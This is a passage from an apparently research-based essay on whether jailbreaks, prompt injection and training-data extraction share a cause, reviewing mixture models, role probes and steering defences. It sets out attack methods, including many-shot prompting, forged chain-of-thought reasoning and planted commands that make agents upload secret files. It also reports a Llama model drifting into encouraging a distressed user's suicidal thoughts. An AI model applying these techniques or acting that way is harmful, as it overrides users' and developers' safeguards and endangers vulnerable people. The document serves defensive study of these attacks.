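If attacks succeed because the layer of trained behaviour is thin, making it thicker should help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it often became more robust to several kinds of attack. The strong form of the view therefore passes a small version of the removal test. But all the attacks were attempts to get harmful answers, so the result isn't evidence about prompt injection or training data extraction.

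*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, though it relies on the 2024 work for that claim. Its defence also intervenes early in the reply, but replaces the apology with an assessment of the request, followed by a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades after it. A defence may therefore not need to extend to every token, if the early tokens do more than set a polite tone.

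### What hundreds of examples do

An attacker can also leave the reply alone and fill the context before it. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, followed by a real harmful request. Five invented exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The exchanges didn't have to match the subject of the final request, as long as they were varied.

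For n examples, the effect followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C n^(−r) + K.

C sets the starting level, r sets how fast the examples take effect, and K is a floor. If K is zero and r is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side, which could raise the chance of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Anil and colleagues got the same kind of curve with harmless examples, such as trivia and logic questions. They take this as some evidence that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without damaging an ability users want. Safety training made a harmful reply less likely at the start of the curve but didn't reduce r, and larger models had a higher r. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power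 law again in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Behaviour as a weighted blend

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical model of how text could have this effect. They write the probability that a model assigns to any text as a mixture of two components,

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. One way to picture the components is as different sources in the training data, say a scammers' forum and a bank's help pages. After the model reads a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the new weight w(s):

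w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = [w / (1 − w)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The odds move towards whichever component makes the prompt more likely. The components themselves stay as they were.

Suppose the bad component always complies with a request for a phishing email and the good one always refuses. The prior odds are 999 to 1 for refusing, so the model complies once in 1,000 requests. An attacker then puts ten sentences before the request, each twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Each sentence doubles the odds of complying, so ten multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 999, and the model complies about 51% of the time. With five such sentences it would comply about 3% of the time, and with fifteen about 97%.

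The example also shows why more safety training may help less than expected. If a developer makes the model a thousand times less likely to comply at the outset, the attacker needs only about ten more sentences to reach the same chance of compliance as before.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ. If each sentence drawn from the bad component adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds on average, then a prompt of

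(1/β)(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. In the worked example, β corresponds to log 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody can separate a real model into its components, so Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B chat as a stand-in for one. They trained the copy to be disagreeable, sampled text from it and fed that text to the original model. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The result fits the theory, although making a model disagreeable is easier than getting it to comply with a dangerous request.

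Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used a similar model to test whether later training lowers the prior weight of a harmful behaviour or makes examples of that behaviour less effective at bringing it back. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that only the prior had changed, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues found in larger models. In small models trained on artificial data, however, enough fine-tuning could stop examples from restoring an unwanted task, although the larger of these models needed more. Trained behaviour may therefore be easy to displace because of the amount and kind of training developers do, in which case different training could make it harder to displace.

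### Assumptions that may fail

The arithmetic of the mixture is sound, and one can write any probability distribution over texts as a blend of others. But Wolf and colleagues' assumptions about the components are doubtful.

The theorem requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, and a real model may not contain one. If a developer trained a model to refuse more firmly as suspicious sentences pile up, the attacker's ten sentences could make the model less likely to comply.

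Each new sentence must also go on supplying evidence. Suppose instead that the first sentence multiplies the odds by 2, the second by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on. However many sentences the attacker adds, together they never multiply the odds by more than 4. The model then complies at most 4 times in 1,003, or about 0.4% of the time. (Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result survives if the evidence shrinks slowly enough.)

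The bad component also needs some weight to begin with. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a different mathematical model to argue that developers can't fully prevent jailbreaks, but they make the related assumption that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful answers a model learned in pre-training. This was reasonable for the language models of the time, since researchers could recover such answers just by changing how the software picks tokens. It is less reasonable for a model whose developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data.

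In a conversation, the model's own replies also become part of the context. If each refusal halves the odds of compliance and each message from the attacker doubles them, the attacker makes no progress. Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem for conversations, the attacker therefore needs more text the more the model has written.

The theorem establishes that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 shows that searching for one can be practical when the attacker has the weights. The proof also covers only the model, so a filter in ordinary application code could still block the output.

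### Drifting out of character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for something like these components inside three open-weight models. They asked the models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity differed most between characters along a line with theatrical and fantastical figures at one end and professional ones at the other. The default assistant was close to the professional end.

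When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that end, it took on other characters more fully. Moving along the line also changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. Drift can happen without an attacker. Models stayed in their usual character when asked for code or practical instructions, but often moved away from it when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or when asked to reflect on how they themselves work. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily while talking with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range along the line reduced such responses without making the models less capable.

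Lu and colleagues conclude that later training steers a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. This supports the general idea behind the strong form. It fits the image of a peeled layer less well, because Gemma's base model already had nearly the same main directions of variation between characters. The assistant character seems to be built partly from consultants and coaches in the pre-training data. A model that drifts away from it moves towards another character rather than turning back into a base model.

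### Injected instructions and memorized text

The strong form of this view explains jailbreaks well. It can account for encoded requests, forced openings, long runs of examples and role-play, and Qi and colleagues weakened some of these attacks with deeper training.

Prompt injection is different because it relies on the assistant's later training rather than displacing it. A base model given an email that contains a command to forward the inbox will probably continue the email or write a reply. An assistant forwards the inbox because developers trained it to follow instructions and use tools. It stays in character, as helpful and businesslike as before, but acts for the attacker instead of the user.

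One successful injection in Nasr and colleagues' experiments presented the attacker's errand as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user asked. A model that carries out this step is still working on the user's task. Stripping away the later training would probably make such attacks harder, not easier as the strong form implies, since a model that follows instructions badly is also bad at following the attacker's. Earlier work by Zverev and colleagues is consistent with this, as the models they fine-tuned to ignore instructions in data also carried out fewer real instructions.

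A defender can reply that competing objectives never depended on the base model alone. Wei and colleagues count instruction-following as one of the objectives, and their forced-opening attack starts with the model's trained obedience to a harmless-looking instruction. Prompt injection would then be a contest between two trained behaviours, following instructions and ignoring the ones in data. This is plausible, but the explanation no longer relies on the thin layer. It is only that some text made one trained behaviour prevail over the other. The authority account at least identifies what went wrong, which is that the model gave a stranger's instruction too much weight.

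The strong form seems to fit training data extraction better, because memorized text does come from pre-training, but it explains only part of the failure. It can explain how an attacker gets past a chat model's training. In the divergence attack, for instance, a chat model stops behaving like an assistant and starts to output training text. It can't explain why the model memorized that text, since base models also output memorized text and have no safety training to displace.

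### What the weak form rules out

The weak form covers all three attacks, but it also covers everything else a model does. Context can make a model answer in French, imitate a pirate, translate after seeing three examples or recite random digits. Any successful attack fits the claim, and a failed one can't count against it, because the attacker may not have found the right text yet. In this form, the account describes only a condition that makes all three attacks possible and doesn't identify anything developers could repair.

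This view does give developers a reason to distrust some defences. A warning in the system prompt can't guarantee anything if the attacker's text can outweigh it. But the weak form of the view covers any attack that works, however hard it is to carry out. An attack that takes one sentence and one that takes 3,000 rounds of computer search both count, though they are very different problems for anyone running an email assistant.

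The account becomes testable if it specifies how much text and searching it takes to change a given behaviour. The mixture model suggests that training can increase these amounts in two ways. It can lower the starting weight w, which makes the attacker add a fixed number of sentences, or it can lower β, which reduces the effect of every sentence. The many-shot results suggest that ordinary safety training lowers only w for jailbreaks. If a training method lowered β for jailbreaks and also made injections and extraction harder, without making the model less useful, that would be good evidence that the three attacks share a cause.

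## The view that the attacks exploit separate failures

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, objected in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer, so an attack that doesn't involve joining the two is not prompt injection. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself.

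According to the separate-causes account, which starts from this distinction, the attacks exploit different failures and need different remedies. Someone chatting with a model that has no application around it can jailbreak the model but cannot carry out a prompt injection, because the context contains no trusted text to override. An attacker can also inject commands into an application whose model has no safety training.

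Willison's main example is also an email assistant. The assistant should forward the latest sales figures if the user tells it to, but the same command from a stranger is an attempt to steal them. By contrast, a model should refuse a request for a napalm recipe no matter who asks. Willison therefore warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may block the recipe request but miss the stranger's command.

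The best argument for separate causes builds on this example. To resist injection, a model has to identify who is asking, and to resist a jailbreak, it has to assess what they are asking for. It can do either one correctly and fail at the other. Avoiding training data extraction is a third task, which requires recognizing when the text it is about to produce is someone else's. An authorized customer may make a harmless request, such as asking the assistant to continue a paragraph, and get back a page of a novel.

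Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, which made jailbreaking a special case of it. An exchange on X involving Willison changed his mind, and he now holds that the two "relate to distinct issues with LLMs".

### Where the definitions overlap

Willison admits that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a good deal. Companies implement many safety features in their chat products as instructions in the system prompt, as OpenAI did with restrictions on the images that ChatGPT could make with DALL-E 3. A user who gets the model to ignore such a restriction has overridden trusted text with untrusted text, so the attack is a prompt injection as well as a jailbreak. Strings of tokens automatically optimised for jailbreaking can also get past prompt injection defences, especially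 defences that use AI to detect attacks.

This weakens the distinction more than Willison allows. Suppose two companies build email assistants on the same model. One relies on the model's training to refuse phishing emails, while the other also forbids them in its system prompt. A user sends both assistants the same request for a phishing email, with the same cover story, and both write it. Under Willison's definitions, the attack is a jailbreak in both cases, but it is also a prompt injection against the second assistant. Yet the model may have failed in the same way both times. Whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text is therefore a good guide to its exposure to injection, but not to what happens inside the model.

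The distinction between who is asking and what they are asking for still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on where a developer wrote the rule.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that mistakenly uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a university's backup program may write to any file on the system, and students may choose where it saves its report. A student who isn't allowed to change the grades file names that file as the destination, and the program overwrites it. The program didn't keep track of the fact that its right to write came from the university while the file name came from the student. Programmers can fix this by making the program use the student's rights whenever it opens a file the student has named.

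An email assistant that forwards the inbox at a stranger's request makes the same mistake with the user's access rights. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that security staff should think of prompt injection this way. The centre published the piece, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

According to David C, comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, which inspired its name, is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so it will never run a visitor's input as a command if the programmer passes that input through a parameterised query. A language model makes no such distinction, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the data or train the model to favour real instructions, but these methods try to add a distinction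 that the underlying technology doesn't have.

David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix the backup program, but they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. The resulting advice is to use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. For instance, while an assistant processes a stranger's email, it should have no more rights than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

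A confused deputy must have rights that the attacker lacks, so the idea fits prompt injection well and the other attacks badly. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a phishing email, the chatbot doesn't open anyone's files or spend anyone's money. If giving the user dangerous knowledge held on the developer's behalf were enough to make it a confused deputy, then anyone who lets a secret slip would be one too, and the term would no longer identify a particular mistake. Some jailbreaks do fit. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, notes that attackers may jailbreak a model to use its tools for their own purposes. Training data extraction fits badly because the text is in the weights, which the model uses for every request, so an assistant with no rights to any file can still recite a memorized novel.

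David C says prompt injection persists because a model only ever predicts the next token, but that is also part of what makes jailbreaks and training data extraction possible.

### Three imagined models

If the attacks have separate causes, then a model could in principle be open to some of them and not to others. Imagine three models, each running the email assistant:

- The unfiltered model has no safety training and never refuses.
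- The clean model has ordinary safety training but has memorized no passages from its training data.
- The ranking model also has ordinary safety training, with the usual gaps, and it never misjudges which source wrote a piece of text or how much authority that source has.

| Model | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Training data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No refusals to break | Open to attack | Open to attack |
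| Clean | Open to attack | Open to attack | Nothing to extract |
| Ranking | Open to attack | Safe | Open to attack |

Something close to the unfiltered model already exists. MITRE records that people alter the weights of open models to remove refusals and share the results in public registries. Willison complains that people who want such models often dismiss prompt injection because they assume defending against it means censoring the model. They would still not want their assistant to send password-reset emails to a stranger, and removing the refusals does not prevent that.

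The clean model's row makes sense even if nobody builds the model. A model can learn what phishing emails are generally like without storing any particular one, and it can follow a command in a web page without storing any training passage.

The ranking model ignores the stranger's email because it gives strangers no authority. It would also resist some jailbreaks. If a user falsely claims that the developer has lifted the safety rules, the model can identify the user as the source of the claim and disregard it. But a user could instead put the request for a phishing email inside a story. The model correctly treats the user as entitled to ask for stories, fails to detect that this one contains a working phishing email, and writes it. Similarly, if the user pastes in the opening of a news article, the model may recite the rest even though it has correctly identified who is asking.

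Of the unfiltered and ranking models in the table, one is open to injection but not to jailbreaks, and the other is open to jailbreaks but not to injection. This looks like what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. If a brain injury leaves one patient able to recognise faces but not to read, reading may simply be the harder task. If another patient can read but can't recognise faces, difficulty doesn't explain both cases, and the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different processes.

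### What the imagined models leave open

People who favour a common cause can reply that the table only lists conditions for harm. An attack needs a target, such as a refusal to overcome or a stored passage to recover, and we learn nothing about the weakness it exploits by removing that target. The unfiltered model may give an attacker's words too much weight, just as an ordinary model does, but have no refusals for them to overcome.

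This reply shows that the unfiltered model isn't evidence about mechanisms, because its immunity to jailbreaks is true by definition. The double dissociation therefore fails too. But the argument is easy to repair by using a different model, one that never misjudges whether a request is harmful but often misjudges who is making it. This model refuses to write a phishing email however cleverly a user disguises the request. It still forwards the user's inbox to a stranger, because forwarding emails is harmless in itself and it mistakes the stranger's request for the user's. The model keeps every ability an attacker might want, including the ability to write a phishing email, so the comparison to an empty house doesn't apply. Together with the ranking model, it restores the double dissociation.

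The reply only partly answers the case of the clean model, because memorized text helps cause its own release, whereas valuables in a house don't help a burglar open the door. The model outputs the rest of a news article partly because its weights make those words likely, so removing the article from the weights removes a cause of the failure as well as something to steal. If a developer has also trained the model not to recite memorized text, getting past that training could work the same way as a jailbreak. But attackers don't always need to get past such training, and when they do, memorization would still be a separate cause.

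The ranking model has the same inbox, tools and knowledge as an ordinary assistant and differs only in judging sources better, so it calls for a different reply. A defender of a common cause can say that no developer could improve that judgement without changing anything else. Perhaps a network that reliably identified who was speaking would have to process text so differently that most jailbreaks would stop working too. Ye and colleagues make a similar proposal, summarised by Willison, which traces injections and some jailbreaks to models that mistake the role of a piece of text. If they are right, a real ranking model would resist more jailbreaks than the table suggests, though it might still comply with a harmful request that an authorised user made openly.

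The mended argument shows that a model could be vulnerable to some of the attacks but not others. This rules out only a very strong version of the common-cause view, on which the attacks succeed or fail together in every possible model. One process may still underlie two of the attacks in the models that developers actually build, and imagining more models can't settle whether it does. For jailbreaks and injections, such a process would have to affect both a model's judgement of who is asking and its judgement of what they want. To cover extraction as well, it would have to explain why the model produces a stored passage when the request is harmless and comes from the right person.

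### How security catalogues group the attacks

Both sides can find support in the catalogues that security organisations publish. One of the best known is the top ten risks for language model applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation. Its new edition, issued in August, ranks prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include input from legitimate users, and says it can result in harmful content or disclosed information.

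According to TechFeed's summary, the new edition of the OWASP list puts jailbreaks under prompt injection and memorized training data under sensitive information disclosure, the second risk listed. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains that the previous edition also treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The full list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also includes hidden context exposure, which appears to cover system prompt extraction.

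MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The July 2026 version has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. The jailbreak entry covers any way of making a model override its safety behaviour, including changes to its weights. Editing the weights doesn't involve a prompt, so on this definition some jailbreaks aren't prompt injections.

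However, the categories overlap. MITRE's entry for prompt injection includes a "direct" form in which the user is the attacker and may be trying to generate harmful content, so the same message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. The grouping is also easy to misreport. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* states that OWASP and MITRE both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but the MITRE entry number it gives is for an entry devoted to jailbreaks.

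The catalogues also classify extraction differently. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* groups training data with information from other users and from data sources connected to the model. System prompts have their own entry, *Extract LLM System Prompt*; according to that entry, an attacker can get one by prompt injection or by finding it in a configuration file. NIST's 2025 taxonomy instead groups training data and system prompts together as information extraction. In January 2024, Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that the edition of NIST's taxonomy current at the time misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

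These groupings are poor evidence about causes because their publishers made them for other purposes. OWASP ranks risks so that developers know what to deal with first. TechFeed reports that about 75% of the ranking comes from practitioners' votes and the other 25% from incident data. MITRE lists steps an attacker might take, and one attack can involve several, such as jailbreaking a model and then getting it to leak data.

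### Which disagreements are about words

Whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection is a question about words, because the disagreement disappears when both sides describe an attack without those terms. Suppose Willison and someone who prefers OWASP's categories watch a user talk a bare model into writing a phishing email. Willison calls it a jailbreak, and the other person calls it a prompt injection. If they described what happened without either term, they would agree about what the user typed, what the developer had trained the model to refuse and what the model wrote. They would also have no reason to make different predictions about the next attempt.

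The same is true of the question of whether a user who overrides the system prompt has performed an injection, or whether only an outsider can. People also dispute whether to call system prompt extraction a "leak" or an "injection", but both labels can be right, because a leak is the result and injection is one way to get it.

The choice of words still has practical effects. A company that buys "prompt injection protection" may get a filter for jailbreaks, and Willison worries that people who dislike censorship will ignore a serious security problem because they have confused the two. These are good reasons to use the terms carefully, but they don't help determine whether the attacks share a cause.

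Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Schneier expects that somebody will eventually find a way to separate data from commands in a language model, while David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. What engineers manage to build will show which of them is right. Another factual question is whether a model that obeys a stranger's email and a model that falls for a disguised request go wrong through the same internal process, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the network.

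## Whether the attacks work through the same internal representations

Researchers study a language model's internal representations by recording its hidden states. A hidden state is a list of numbers, often thousands, that a layer computes for each token in the context and that later layers use. A property of the text often corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along that direction can change how the model treats the text. If jailbreaks and prompt injections share a mechanism, hidden states should shift along the same direction when either attack succeeds, and pushing them back should make both attacks fail more often.

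### Which role the text seems to come from

Behavioural studies had already suggested that role labels only weakly influence models. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. In a study of role learning from the same year, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on fixed pairings of roles and tasks can teach it to use a shortcut, such as a passage's position, instead of the role label.

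Ye and colleagues point out that such results have two possible explanations. The model may fail to register which role a passage belongs to, or it may register the role correctly and ignore the ranking. To find out which, they trained role probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a token's hidden state h and estimates the probability of each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s).

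The sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and b. The probability for the user role is called the token's "Userness". The probability for the model's own reasoning is called its "CoTness", named after chain of thought, the working notes some models write before they answer.

In ordinary conversations, role labels and writing style go together. Text labelled as user sounds like questions and requests, while text labelled as reasoning sounds like someone thinking aloud, so a probe trained on these conversations could do well by recognising style alone. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, identical except for the role label around them. Wording and subject then don't help predict the role, so the probe can learn only the trace that the label leaves on the hidden states.

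The probes worked on a conversation even though they had not been trained on any. In a chat about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When the researchers removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the entire chat as the user's, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and scored 2% as user text.

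They repeated the experiment with 200 conversations on four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. User-style text had a Userness of between 84% and nearly 100% when labelled correctly, and 76 to 88% when labelled as tool output, so the wrong label made only a modest difference. The mislabelled text never scored above 20% for the tool role. An ordinary injection creates the same conflict between style and label, since a command that sounds like a user's arrives in a web page.

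Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can't distinguish text written in the style of a role from text labelled with that role. Their probes don't fully establish this, because a probe reduces a hidden state to a few weighted sums, and two different hidden states can give the same sums. They concede in a footnote that the two features are the same only up to "overlapping linear projections". The evidence better supports the conclusion that labels and style both affect the hidden state, and that linear probes give much the same results for both.

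Position can mislead a model too. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tokens near the start of the context scored almost 100% as system text even without a label, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This agrees with the shortcut that Wang and others found. The role scores are also somewhat related to behaviour. Ye and colleagues used them to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction in 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, taken from Geng and colleagues. The scores gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length alone. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

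### Attacks that imitate a trusted role

Training teaches reasoning models to act on the conclusions in their own notes. Ye and colleagues built an attack that exploits this by placing text that resembles the model's notes in a user's message or a web page. The text includes an invented justification for complying.

The experiment used six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests. Neither the plain requests nor standard jailbreaks succeeded more than 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, success rose to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models and above 80% on the other three. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the argument as someone else's.

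The same forgery strengthened prompt injection. The researchers had agents summarise web pages containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The agents followed the command 0 to 2% of the time, except for gpt-oss-20b, which followed it 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

The researchers reversed the removal test by adding a suspected cause to two kinds of attack, and both grew stronger. This is good evidence that jailbreaks and injections can exploit the same weakness, but it doesn't show that they normally do, because most jailbreaks don't use forged reasoning.

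To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model reword each forged passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The jailbreaks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the passages' CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

If misread roles explain these attacks, the role scores should predict which ones work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 jailbreak attempts on gpt-oss-20b into groups by the CoTness of the forged text. Half of the attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

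For injections, they placed a single command, again to upload a secret file, in 212 different framings. Some said the command came from the user, some said it came from a tool, and others didn't indicate a source. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command's own tokens had the lowest Userness to 70% where they had the highest. In a regression that controlled for the declared source, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

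These relationships are strong, but the researchers manipulated only the text, changing its style or framing and then measuring the role score and the attack's success. The experiments therefore show that style and framing affect success. They don't show whether the effect passes through the quantity the probe measures, or whether the text changes that quantity and the model's obedience separately.

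Mogford (2026), in *Role confusion: Sounding like the cause is indistinguishable from being it*, compares the second possibility to a thermometer, which registers a fever without causing it. Mogford reproduced the main results on the same model with 16 harmful requests, then tried to change the model's hidden states without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. Pushing them along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attempts also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak.

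A less targeted method replaced the hidden states of a whole forged passage with those of its reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Two of Mogford's observations do count against the causal claim, though neither is decisive because they come from only 16 requests. About 95% of the internal difference between the forged and reworded passages lay outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness stopped predicting success once style was held fixed.

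One of the original paper's authors replied that the probe's direction is an effect of the real cause, and defended the causal claim using instrumental variables, a method from economics. Only the framing of the injected command changed, so whatever explains the correlation must respond to both real labels and false declarations, and must influence obedience. The author argues that anything fitting this description is either role perception or a component of it.

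The argument assumes that the framing affects obedience in no other way, which is doubtful. Declaring that a command comes from the user may also make it stand out from the surrounding encyclopedia article. The framing could then raise the role score and, separately, make the model more likely to act on a command it might otherwise have overlooked.

### Changing the role signal directly

*Steering Role Confusion* (2026), a blog post by Zhang, Lee and Park, describes a more direct test on gpt-oss-20b. They recorded the hidden states of one command after declaring that it came from the user, and again after declaring that it came from a tool. They subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a direction from "tool" to "user". Adding multiples of this direction to the hidden states of a command declared to be tool output raised the attack's success rate from almost 0 to nearly 80%.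 Subtracting multiples of it from the hidden states of a command declared to be the user's lowered the rate to almost 0. They ran 50 attempts at each multiple.

This is the best evidence that something like role perception causes injections to succeed, because the hidden states changed while the text stayed the same. However, the direction contains everything that differed between the two declarations, including any difference in how much the command stood out. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of injection, and it did not test forged reasoning.

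Results from other models give less support to role confusion as a general explanation. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a Microsoft defence that changes a model's hidden states as it reads tool output. Steering along the role direction changed how often injections succeeded in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-30B at a comparable strength. Yet Ye and colleagues found that user-style text kept its high Userness under a tool label in four models, including Qwen3-30B. A model can therefore misread a role, as measured by the probe, without the misreading controlling its behaviour.

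A different direction did work in Qwen3-30B. Russinovich compared the model's hidden states when it followed a planted command with those when it resisted, then subtracted the difference from the hidden state of every token of tool output. Fitted separately to five models, this method cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted commands, from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. Obeying a planted command seems to have an internal pattern that researchers can find and suppress, but it need not be the same pattern that represents text as sounding like a user.

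The method worked much less well on attacks that alter a detail of a legitimate action. For example, a user might ask the email assistant to send a colleague a report, and a planted sentence changes only the address. An adaptive attacker still got past the defence in 13 of 18 such cases. Probes on the planted text could not predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail (AUROC 0.527), but probes applied while the model was writing that detail reached 0.824 to 0.903. In the successful attacks, the model typically copied the planted sentence into its own reasoning and acted on it later. Prompt injection itself may therefore involve more than one internal process.

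Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between reading a role and controlling behaviour. They gave a small Qwen model the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. Probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training.

But steering along this role direction left the success rate of attacks in a simulated Slack workspace near its initial 34.6%. Steering along a direction fitted to successful and failed attacks in that workspace lowered the rate to 21.2%. The fitted directions did not work well in other settings. One derived from controlled tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it had little effect on attacks through Slack or through text planted in an agent's memory.

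If each route needs its own direction, a single direction for both injections and jailbreaks looks unlikely. But the poor transfer may be partly due to how the directions were estimated. A direction estimated from Slack attacks can pick up incidental features of Slack conversations as well as whatever makes the model obey, and those features would not help on other routes.

### Jailbreaks and the refusal direction

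Ye and colleagues studied only jailbreaks that impersonate a trusted role. Research on jailbreaks that don't, such as a request for a phishing email placed inside a story, has mostly examined how models refuse.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes the direction as approximately one-dimensional and limits the finding to conventional chat models. The result suggests a simple theory in which every successful jailbreak keeps the model's hidden states from moving far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal.

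*HARC* complicates that theory. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and compared three kinds of jailbreak while the model was reading the prompt:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Stays intact | Suppressed |
| Prompt refined by a second model | Driven negative | Active |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

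These patterns look like more than one failure. With the role-play persona, the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, which resembles what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. The model represents the request disguised as code as nearly harmless, which fits their idea of mismatched generalization. The refined prompt is odder, because the model complies even though the refusal signal is active.

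For the persona and the refined prompt, both signals returned strongly after the model had started its answer, when it was too late to redirect it. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

A single direction at a single layer also does not fully account for refusal. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, traced refusal to a sparse pattern spread over several layers and tokens. Automatically optimised jailbreaks can suppress the final refusal signal while the earlier pattern often survives, so a jailbreak that defeats the last step may leave the earlier ones working. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examined prompts that an optimiser had pushed away from the refusal direction at layer 18. These prompts fell between harmful and harmless ones at that layer, but had moved towards the harmful ones by layer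 32.

The refusal direction also makes steering experiments harder to interpret. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering models towards or away from other behaviours could raise jailbreak success by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%. It attributes this to overlap between the steering directions and the part of the hidden state involved in refusal. Steering along the role directions, or along the line between characters that Lu and colleagues found, could have the same problem. If pushing along a "user" direction made a jailbreak more successful, researchers would need to check that they hadn't just pushed the model away from refusing.

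### How much jailbreaks have in common

Detectors can pick out many kinds of jailbreak from a model's hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts can be distinguished from benign ones in several model families, including one that doesn't use the standard transformer architecture. So the jailbreak prompts have something in common, but it may only be that they are long, elaborate or strange, and a feature can reliably identify jailbreaks without helping them work.

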